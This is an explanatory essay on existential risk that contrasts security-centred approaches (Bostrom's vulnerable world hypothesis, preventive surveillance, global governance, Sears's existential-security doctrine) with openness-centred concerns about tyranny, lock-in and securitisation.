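# Security-centred and openness-centred approaches to existential risk

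## What existential risk, security and openness mean in this dispute

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of what its future could have held. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. People who worry about these dangers disagree about how to reduce them. Supporters of a security-centred approach want to prevent dangerous acts by restricting materials and knowledge, watching the people who could misuse them, enforcing the rules, and binding states to common commitments. Supporters of an openness-centred approach seek safety in open knowledge, dispersed power and public decisions, and want to keep many possible futures within reach.

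In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores whom scientists should tell if they find a cheap way to kill millions of people, and who should get the power to respond. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen if he hides his reason, and explaining it would spread the secret. He goes to the US government, which shuts the physics departments but cannot say why. The idle physicists speculate about the reason. Some guess correctly, and some of those tell others. Foreign scientists discover the method independently. After a few cities are destroyed, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and perhaps execute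 people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more.

A reader inclined towards security will conclude that the police powers came too late, and Bostrom does hold that some inventions would require worldwide surveillance before anyone makes them. A reader inclined towards openness will notice that the public never learns enough to judge whether the ban is necessary, and that everything depends on whoever runs the raids. Both readings are fair. Going further requires defining each side's main terms, because the two sides do not always mean the same thing by them.

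### What counts as existential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning. He classified dangers by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. Genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, with an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 rewording, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, specified *premature* extinction and the loss of potential for *desirable* development. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term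 potential. *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes Ord at length, lists three ways this could happen: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia.

Whether a tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe depends largely on whether it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if it ruled the whole world permanently. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) includes the case of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Critics of surveillance can therefore raise tyranny as an existential risk in its own right. A world police force that stopped the laboratory's weapon but never gave up its power could be an existential catastrophe under the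 definition its own advocates use. Harm caused by the response to a risk is called response risk.

Permanence is also impossible to observe. People living a year after a global takeover could not know whether the regime would last for ever or fall within a decade. If the definition depended on the actual outcome, they could not say whether they had suffered an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore leans towards defining existential catastrophe by expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A takeover then counts if it drastically lowers the expected value of humanity's future when it happens, even if the regime later proves fragile.

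Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering very large worldwide harm whether or not humanity recovers. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry from the effective altruism community, limits its term to irreversible harm, so a worldwide collapse from which humanity could recover is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom's 2019 argument mostly concerns catastrophes that fall short of existential. He defines the "devastation" of civilisation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, well over a billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He sets the threshold there because he thinks people would accept a large increase in surveillance to prevent harm far smaller than extinction, such as the occasional destruction of a whole region. That is plausible, but it also means that a lesser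 danger can justify drastic powers, and critics scrutinise this step most closely.

Bostrom's grid also faces a moral objection. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises it for classing genocide as merely local harm. Bostrom's later paper partly answers this by accepting that European ships and arms were a civilisation-destroying technology from the point of view of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. I think the definition's logic easily withstands the objection, but its tone is harder to defend, because "humanity's potential" can easily come to mean the potential of whoever is speaking.

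### Risk that stays low, and arrangements that stay fixed

Ord's name for the goal is existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". (The political scientist Nathan Sears uses the same two words for a policy doctrine that puts human survival at the centre of security.) Staying low is the hard part. If humanity held the risk at 1 per cent per century, it would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. Suppose instead that it cut the risk by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The chance of surviving every century, with no end date, would be

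(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

The product stays above 90 per cent because the risks shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 0.1. A tiny constant risk would also suffice. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1 per cent over a trillion years, according to the forum post. Ord does not ask for zero risk and warns that trying to reach it may backfire.

Continually reducing existential risk probably requires lasting institutions, but people may be unable to get rid of an institution built to last for centuries.

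Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The drawback is that a bad singleton would lack the outside influences that can correct a bad government today. A badly run state loses people to emigration and falls behind its competitors, and its citizens can look abroad for something better to copy.

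Lock-in is the lasting fixation of values, institutions or a distribution of power, so that later generations cannot change them. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, finds this idea too narrow, because rulers might be able to change course for thousands of years and never want to. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under it, a feature of the world locks in at a given moment if there was real doubt beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious probability afterwards. This makes lock-in a matter of degree, and Forethought accepts that no sharp line separates it from ordinary cases of history taking one path rather than another.

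Nobody has yet fixed a society for that long, because rulers die, their children disagree with them, and their supporters drift. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Forethought describes a dominant power that trains an AI to enforce a written constitution, stores copies of it in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not strayed. This scenario is speculative, but it answers the objection that societies have always changed.

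A singleton makes lock-in easier, and some writers have equated the two. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, reports that Riedel in 2021 defined lock-in as an AI singleton with stable values. Yet either can exist without the other. A world republic with free elections would be a singleton, but voters could change its policies every few years. As Forethought describes, two rival countries could bind themselves indefinitely through a treaty that AI systems enforce on both, without a world government.

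### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Scholars of international relations also study security as something people do with words, which they call securitisation. The standard account is a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), a critique of a widely read essay on AI and national security, sets out the steps. A speaker whom the audience regards as an authority identifies something that must survive, called the referent object, declares that its existence is under threat, and proposes extraordinary measures in response. The attempt fails unless the audience accepts this. If it does, the normal rules of politics give way, and previously indefensible measures look legitimate or even obligatory.

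In Deogin's toy example, country A builds a coal power station near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody would expect B to bomb the station. But if A fires a missile that kills five people, B might seriously consider bombing the launch site, so the number of deaths alone does not explain the difference in response.

Szilard's real history fits the pattern quite well and shows that people who persuade a state that something threatens its survival do not get to choose how it responds. He got Albert Einstein, the most famous scientist alive, to join him in writing to President Roosevelt. The government came to accept the danger and responded with the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb. Many of the project's scientists justified their part in it by the threat of a German bomb. After the war, as Bostrom recounts, many of them wanted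 international control of atomic energy but found that the decision was no longer theirs.

In macrosecuritisation, the referent object is something larger than a nation, up to the whole of humanity. Deogin, following Sears, thinks the choice has large effects, because governments trying to protect the nation seek weapons and supremacy, while those trying to protect humanity have more reason to restrain one another. The threats can still be real. Deogin grants that physical facts make some issues easier to securitise, but holds that the speech and its reception are decisive. That seems too strong for the bomb made of glass and a battery, because the destruction of the first city would probably convince more people of the threat than any speech.

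### Three meanings of openness and three of security

People use "openness" to mean at least three things. Open knowledge means anyone can read the research and use the technology. Open power means many people share in decisions and can remove the people who make them. Open futures means later generations can still choose between very different ways of living.

A society can easily have one kind of openness without the others. A company can release an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, without having to answer to anyone for what it builds next. A democracy can keep its most dangerous laboratories secret and still let voters remove the government responsible for the secrecy. Some of Bostrom's more modest proposals would restrict access to biotechnology, but a parliament could debate such laws line by line in public. He suggests licensing amateur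 biologists and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, so that not everyone owns a synthesis machine.

Distributing power also does not guarantee that many different futures remain possible. Forethought imagines a society without a dictator that can design its descendants' preferences and gives every descendant the moral opinions of its own time. Bostrom observes that a good singleton, a world order with one highest authority, might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. Such a world could in principle leave more ways of life available than a world of free but like-minded states, although people would have to trust the authority to keep them available.

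"Security" is equally ambiguous. Sometimes it means protection from harm, sometimes the work of police, intelligence services and armies, and sometimes the framing that securitisation theory describes. Protection often comes without the other two. Deogin notes that technical standards, testing and many legal duties for AI developers belong to ordinary politics. The agencies' work can also put everyone in more danger, as when the Cold War rivals built up about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them. Scientists had some success in presenting the ozone hole as a threat to all humanity without handing the problem to the intelligence services.

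A treaty also need not involve mass surveillance. States might agree to close a class of weapons plants and let inspectors visit the sites, without monitoring private messages. Whether that would be enough depends on the weapon, because inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant but could hardly find every battery if a weapon could be made with one.

### Where the main writers stand

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the study of existential risk into three waves. The first began in the early 2000s among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human biology. The second grew after 2009 with the effective altruism movement and its longtermism, which seeks to create as much value as possible over the very long run. In the third, more recent wave, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have turned attention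 to global systems. Beard and Torres warn that these waves are not schools and that many scholars have moved between them. Similarly, few people hold a purely security-centred or purely openness-centred approach.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. He argues that if a fatal technology lies ahead, the world would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He leaves open whether one does, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. Sears wants states' security policies to put protecting humanity's survival ahead of protecting the nation. Deogin shares that preference and regards the national-security framing of AI as a danger in its own right.

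Critics of emergency powers expect them to strengthen the people who already have the most power. Advocates of open knowledge expect that when more people understand a danger, more can work on a defence. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too much on governance. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, reject the principle that people who care about the long-term future should concentrate overwhelmingly on existential risk. They argue that it also matters whether any values, institutions or distributions of power become locked in, and which ones.

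## The argument for preventive policing and strong global governance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning mildly harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people have not been especially careful. People cannot un-invent a technology, so humanity's present strategy amounts to hoping that the urn holds no black balls. The balls also include scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people, so a new way of running criminal gangs could in principle be a black ball.

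His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The threshold for devastation is again the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

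Three features define the semi-anarchic default condition, and the present world has all of them. First, states have limited means of preventive policing. They cannot monitor people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, so murders still happen in well-run countries. Second, global governance is limited, because no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few people, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

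Someone can believe the hypothesis and still expect humanity to survive, because leaving the default condition would remove the danger. A vulnerability can also end without that change. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where a bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery, the danger begins with the discovery and ends when somebody finds an affordable defence or society has regressed too far to build the bomb. If no defence is possible and society does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

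### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is the standard example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would last only a few years. A bomb that destroys only one city can still qualify if it is easy enough to make, because hundreds of people would each use one independently.

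In a Type-2a vulnerability, a new technology gives powerful actors with fairly normal motives a reason to do the damage. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, largely thanks to submarines, and this removed much of the temptation to attack first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and warheads were so fragile that one explosion could destroy others over a wide area. Whichever side struck first would have come through fairly unharmed, or at least believed it would. Each side would have known the other was making the same calculation.

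"Worse global warming" illustrates a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each do a little damage. Suppose the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that temperatures rose by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Each driver and factory would gain by burning fuel, and their combined emissions would devastate civilisation, although no single driver or factory could do so alone.

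A Type-0 vulnerability can cause disaster without bad motives or bad incentives. In the "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead. If scientists knew of such a risk and continued because they feared a rival, he would classify the case as Type-2a. In a note he adds that a race to build superintelligent machines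 could put a leading developer in that position.

### Restricting technology

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing what people want, policing individuals extremely well, and governing the world effectively. He thinks the first two can help in particular cases but offer no general protection.

Halting technological development altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. He finds this unrealistic, and thinks success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He thinks narrow restraint makes more sense. For example, a laser method of enriching uranium might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also lower one of the main barriers to building a bomb, so he would rather researchers did not develop it.

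Differential technological development means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up protective ones. This makes sense even if somebody will eventually invent everything that is possible, because a defence is most useful if it arrives before the weapon. Bostrom recommends boosting outbreak monitoring, air filtration and tools for detecting secret weapons programmes. He also recommends caution about DNA synthesis machines and staying out of bioweapons entirely. Scientists often answer that somebody else will do the work anyway. He replies that if a scientist's effort makes no difference to the date of a discovery, it is a waste of money, and if it does make a difference, even a month could matter.

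Safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom does not solve the problem of making protective work profitable. The standard remedy is to tax technologies that harm third parties, and Nielsen wonders about an "AI danger tax" like a carbon tax. An AI danger tax would have to put a price on harms that have not happened yet.

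Even a well-funded programme would mostly gain time. Bostrom concedes that differential development does not remove a danger that persists because protection is much harder to invent than destruction, or because attackers keep the advantage even when technology is near its limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is similarly pessimistic about relying on defensive technology under light regulation, because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

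In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković doubts that invention is as random as drawing from an urn, because technologies grow out of one another in traceable steps. Researchers could therefore map what is possible, much as a strategy game's "tech tree" does, mark the dangerous branches and leave them unexplored. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about restricting technology to that of a driver who does not know which of a car's thousands of parts has failed and concludes that repair is hopeless. A mechanic can find the fault without knowing every part in detail, because he has a good mental map of how they fit together.

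Bostrom partly anticipated this objection, admitting that differential development makes no sense if every ball is a complete surprise. He suggests imagining balls with textures that hint at their colour, and strings that tie some balls to others. The disagreement is then about how good the hints are, and Nielsen gives reasons to think they may be poor. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War and an expert on explosives, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would think a planet-wide one absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, any of them could start one with a little oxygen and a strong spark.

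On that planet, anyone who knew enough to map the danger would know most of what they needed to light the fire. Bostrom remarks in a note that risk assessment can itself raise risk by producing dangerous information. Nielsen recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor once outlined to a writer how little a crude nuclear bomb would take, and that another physicist then worked out the design. A map of dangerous technologies would need guarding, and whoever made it would face Szilard's problem of whom to tell. Mapping still looks worthwhile where people can already partly see the danger, as in biotechnology. It helps least against a discovery that nobody suspects, which is the case the urn illustrates.

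### Changing what people want

The value of improving people's motives depends on how many people have to change. A first-strike weapon would be much less alarming if the two states that possessed it felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is at least conceivable, but changing everybody's is harder. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to raise that threshold from 1 per cent to 2, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

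Moral improvement offers even less protection against a weapon that anyone can make. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. He explains his reasoning in a few lines but does not show the short calculation behind it.

Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. He suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a number between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. Suppose the range starts at one attacker and covers k orders of magnitude, and that the residual contains R people who each attack once. Civilisation falls if the number needed is R or lower, and for any R within the range the chance of that is

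P = log₁₀(R) / k

Halving R lowers log₁₀(R) by log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, so P falls by 0.30/k, which is 0.10 if k is 3 and 0.05 if k is 6.

The figures of 10 and 5 are strictly percentage points. They equal 10 and 5 per cent of the risk only if the residual was just large enough to make devastation certain. If the risk started at 50 per cent, 10 percentage points would be a fifth of it. If the residual was far larger than any attack would require, halving it would not reduce the risk.

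Bostrom's own illustration suggests a k of about 3. He supposes that a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, and that the toll may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the 15 per cent threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it would take 1,200 attackers if each killed a million, 120 at ten million, 12 at a hundred million, two at a billion and one if a single attack killed everyone. A range from 1 to 1,200 is about three orders of magnitude, which gives the 10 per cent figure. Cutting a residual of 2,000 people to 1,000 would save civilisation only if each attacker killed a million. To lower the risk from certainty to one half, the residual would have to shrink about 32-fold if k is 3, and a thousandfold if k is 6.

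The same calculation applies to the police, although Bostrom does not say so. An agency that stopped half of all attackers would achieve no more than a programme that reformed half of them. Even stopping 99 in 100 would cut a near-certain risk by only two-thirds if k is 3, and by a third if k is 6. This explains why he repeatedly calls for extremely reliable policing. It also means a fairly good surveillance state could have most of the drawbacks of a perfect one with much less of the benefit.

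The size of the residual is largely guesswork. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which comes to over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He reasons that human character varies enough that hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen might each motivate someone.

Destructive feelings, at least, seem common. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues asked 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia how far they agreed with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". They grouped the answers statistically and found a "High Chaos" group that tended to agree strongly with every statement, including one about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity. This group made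 up between 3 per cent of the British sample and 10 per cent of the Canadian one. Another 8 to 13 per cent wanted to tear down institutions in the hope of building something better.

Agreeing with a statement in a survey requires no action, however. Many British and American respondents who gave middling answers admitted they tend not to take surveys seriously, and some of the extreme answers may also be jokes. If 3 per cent of people really feel this way, only one in 30,000 of them would need to act for Bostrom's figure of one in a million to be right. The survey cannot show whether the proportion who would act is higher or lower than that.

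In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue that at least a handful of people alive would almost certainly choose to exterminate humanity, but they doubt that such people could do it. At present, doing so would almost certainly take a group whose members shared the motive, and few ideologies could supply one. One candidate is the belief that a better world can follow only from the destruction of this one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people, held such a belief. Another is a form of environmentalism based on the idea that humanity is a disease. A third is the view that ending all life would be justified because it would end suffering, though no known violent group has adopted it. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation in the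 near to medium term.

This is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns a future technology that removes the need for a group. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves describe how new tools keep lowering the skill needed to engineer microbes. Doubts about the residual's size also matter less than they seem to. If Bostrom has overestimated it tenfold, a near-certain risk falls by at most a third for k = 3 and a sixth for k = 6.

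A more damaging doubt is whether any technology will ever put so much power in one person's hands. The optimistic view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. One argument for this view is that if disaster were easy to cause, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that chance explores very few of the ways matter can be arranged, while someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He also calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The difficulty of obtaining the materials is what protects people. None of this shows that an easier method exists, and Nielsen, who implicitly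 believed in a friendly world for most of his life, now leaves the question open.

### Watching everyone

If somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction and the materials are widely available, the remaining option is to catch attackers while they prepare. Bostrom describes what this might take in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

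People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor places. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both machines and people monitor the officers. Encrypting messages would be pointless, because the tag can record whatever the wearer types. Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian names to remind readers what else such a system could do.

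Bostrom thinks monitoring the whole world might soon be affordable. He calculates that it would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year, so the claim holds only if world output exceeds $112 trillion. At market exchange rates, output is now at about that level or a little above it. Nine years of monitoring would cost about $10 trillion, and Bostrom estimates that the world spent more than that on nuclear arms during the Cold War. He expects the system to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

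The $140 is a supposition, though, and he gives no breakdown. It is also an average, and in a country with an income of $1,000 per head, the tags would cost 14 per cent of income. Rich countries would have to cover much of that cost, because a few unmonitored countries could defeat the purpose of the system.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than money. If the software flagged one person in a thousand each day, officers would have to judge 8 million feeds. If the world contained 8,000 real plotters, nearly every alarm would be false. Bostrom thinks that if several cities had just been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

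Surveillance might also create attackers. Ćirković's example is Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death, the young astrophysicist Ye Wenjie comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. Growing surveillance could then slide into tyranny and produce more would-be destroyers, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. He supports this with the novel and scholarship on totalitarian regimes, but offers no data on who becomes an attacker.

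The effect would matter most if the policing were mediocre. A system that doubled the number of attackers and stopped half of them would leave the world as vulnerable as before, while one that stopped nearly all of them would still bring a large benefit. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world.

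### Governing states

Police cannot stop their own government from launching missiles. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars in history depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. His remedy for a safe first strike is effective global governance, which he says would make the solution trivial. A global institution would order every state to dismantle its weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary to ensure that none rebuilt them. Alternatively, it could keep its own nuclear arsenal as a precaution against cheating. Almost all the difficulty lies in creating an institution that can make nuclear powers disarm.

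The remedy for worse global warming is similar, because some states would let others bear the cost of cutting emissions unless an institution could compel them to contribute. Mass surveillance would add little, since emissions take time to accumulate and governments can punish polluters afterwards. Surprising strangelets are a different case, in which one experimenter's caution could help only if careless experimenters did not go on to run the same experiment.

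If mass destruction became easy, preventing it might require both preventive policing and strong global governance. If one person with a germ could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is otherwise admirably governed and refuses because its constitution protects privacy. This may be his hardest conclusion for people with liberal commitments to accept, because it makes upholding a respected constitutional right grounds for outside pressure.

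The powers Bostrom has in mind are narrow in principle. Police would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and global institutions would need to settle only disputes that would cause devastation if left unresolved. But the hypothesis does not require these powers to be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, under the hypothesis, it would theoretically be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency.

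### Why the powers would have to come first

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a black ball appears and still act in time. They need years to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up the institutions to implement it, and one state may change its mind while another is coming round. During the Cold War both sides knew that they might be annihilated, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that states dealt successfully with ozone depletion, but he is reluctant to assume that they would do as well with a technology that gave them stronger reasons to cheat.

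Surveillance on the scale of the Panopticon would also take many years to build, and governments might have far less warning than that. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a paper last week, and that a blogger seeking readers is now uploading a post explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have days, or only hours, to respond. If explaining the danger would spread the knowledge behind it, they might have to act before they could tell the public why.

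Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. A later government could then switch it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, designers could require several independent bodies to consent before the system operates, and could have it release only the information that a particular decision needs. Bostrom thinks cryptography and careful design might make such a system resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely this is in practice. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, by forestalling a worse system that a frightened government would build in a crisis.

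That last point is plausible, and the timing argument as a whole is the best reason to act before there is proof of danger. But the argument is very hard to limit. A black ball may appear without warning, so a century without one would not show that the system was unnecessary. People who built it on these grounds would struggle to say what evidence could persuade them to dismantle it.

### What Bostrom leaves undecided

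Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon or a world government. He says that he has discussed almost none of the arguments against them, and warns readers not to infer that those arguments are weak. He does list several. Better social control could help despots survive rebellions. Constant observation could make people bland and guarded, and let a majority impose its opinions on everyone. An interest group or a pernicious ideology could capture a world government and turn it into a bad singleton. He barely discusses how governments have actually used such powers.

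He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He doesn't say what that probability is, so two people who put it at 1 per cent and 50 per cent could both follow his argument and support opposite policies. In the meantime he suggests more modest measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials, checking who buys them, and improving protection for whistleblowers, but warns that these would cover only some of the possible dangers. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, however, he has since argued that advanced AI may be worth a risk of extinction because of what it could do for people now alive.

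Bostrom's low threshold for devastation also makes the dangers harder to compare, because civilisation could recover from many events that meet it but not from a permanent world tyranny. Somebody who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future might therefore accept a considerable risk of devastation to avoid a much smaller risk of tyranny. Bostrom replies only that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to protect against Type-1 threats, and does not say how much.

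## The argument for making humanity's survival the aim of security policy

Bostrom's freedom tags would monitor individuals. A second group of security-centred writers starts instead with states, which own the most destructive existing weapons, and relies mainly on getting states to restrain one another.

In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) turned this position into a policy doctrine for dangers that people create, such as nuclear war and AI, and that could cause the collapse of civilisation or even human extinction. The doctrine excludes asteroid strikes because people do not cause them.

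### How Sears's framework differs from national and human security

Governments and international bodies already use two other doctrines. National security protects the state. Human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individual people from dangers such as hunger, disease and repression. Sears thought both have serious limits when a danger threatens everyone at once. The table compares Sears's framework with the usual meanings of the other two.

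| | National security | Human security | Sears's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object (what must survive) | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Core value | Independence and territory | Personal safety and dignity | Humanity's survival |
| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Hunger, disease, violence, repression | Human-made dangers that could end civilisation or the species |
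| Means | Armed force, deterrence, alliances | Development, aid, human rights | Mutual restraint, resilience and a broad range of capabilities |
| Actors | Each state for itself | States, international bodies, charities | States and global political institutions |
| Time horizon | Years to decades | Mainly people now alive | Many generations |

Human security covers every living person, but pursuing it is different from pursuing humanity's survival. An official who counts harm to individuals will tend to spend money on fighting malaria, which kills people this year, rather than on preventing an extinction that probably won't happen this year. The time horizon matters because such an official also has no reason to count the generations that extinction would prevent.

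Sears warned that pursuing national security could even make existential threats more severe. Suppose that each of two rival states can start a weapons programme that lowers its own chance of defeat by 5 percentage points, raises its rival's by 5, and adds 1 point to the chance that both peoples die. Whatever the rival does, starting lowers a state's own total risk by 4 points, so a government concerned only with its own nation's safety has reason to start. If both start, the changes in the chance of defeat cancel out, and both nations are less safe than before because they face 2 extra points of extinction risk.

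In the same invented example, a government that cared only about its own nation would reject the programme if it added 6 points of extinction risk instead of 1. National security is therefore a bad guide when the nation's own advantage is larger than the shared danger, or when leaders underestimate that danger. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons and accepts that it will succeed only if states see it as part of their national interest. That makes the doctrine less utopian than it sounds, although states will find it hardest to accept when national security and humanity's survival conflict.

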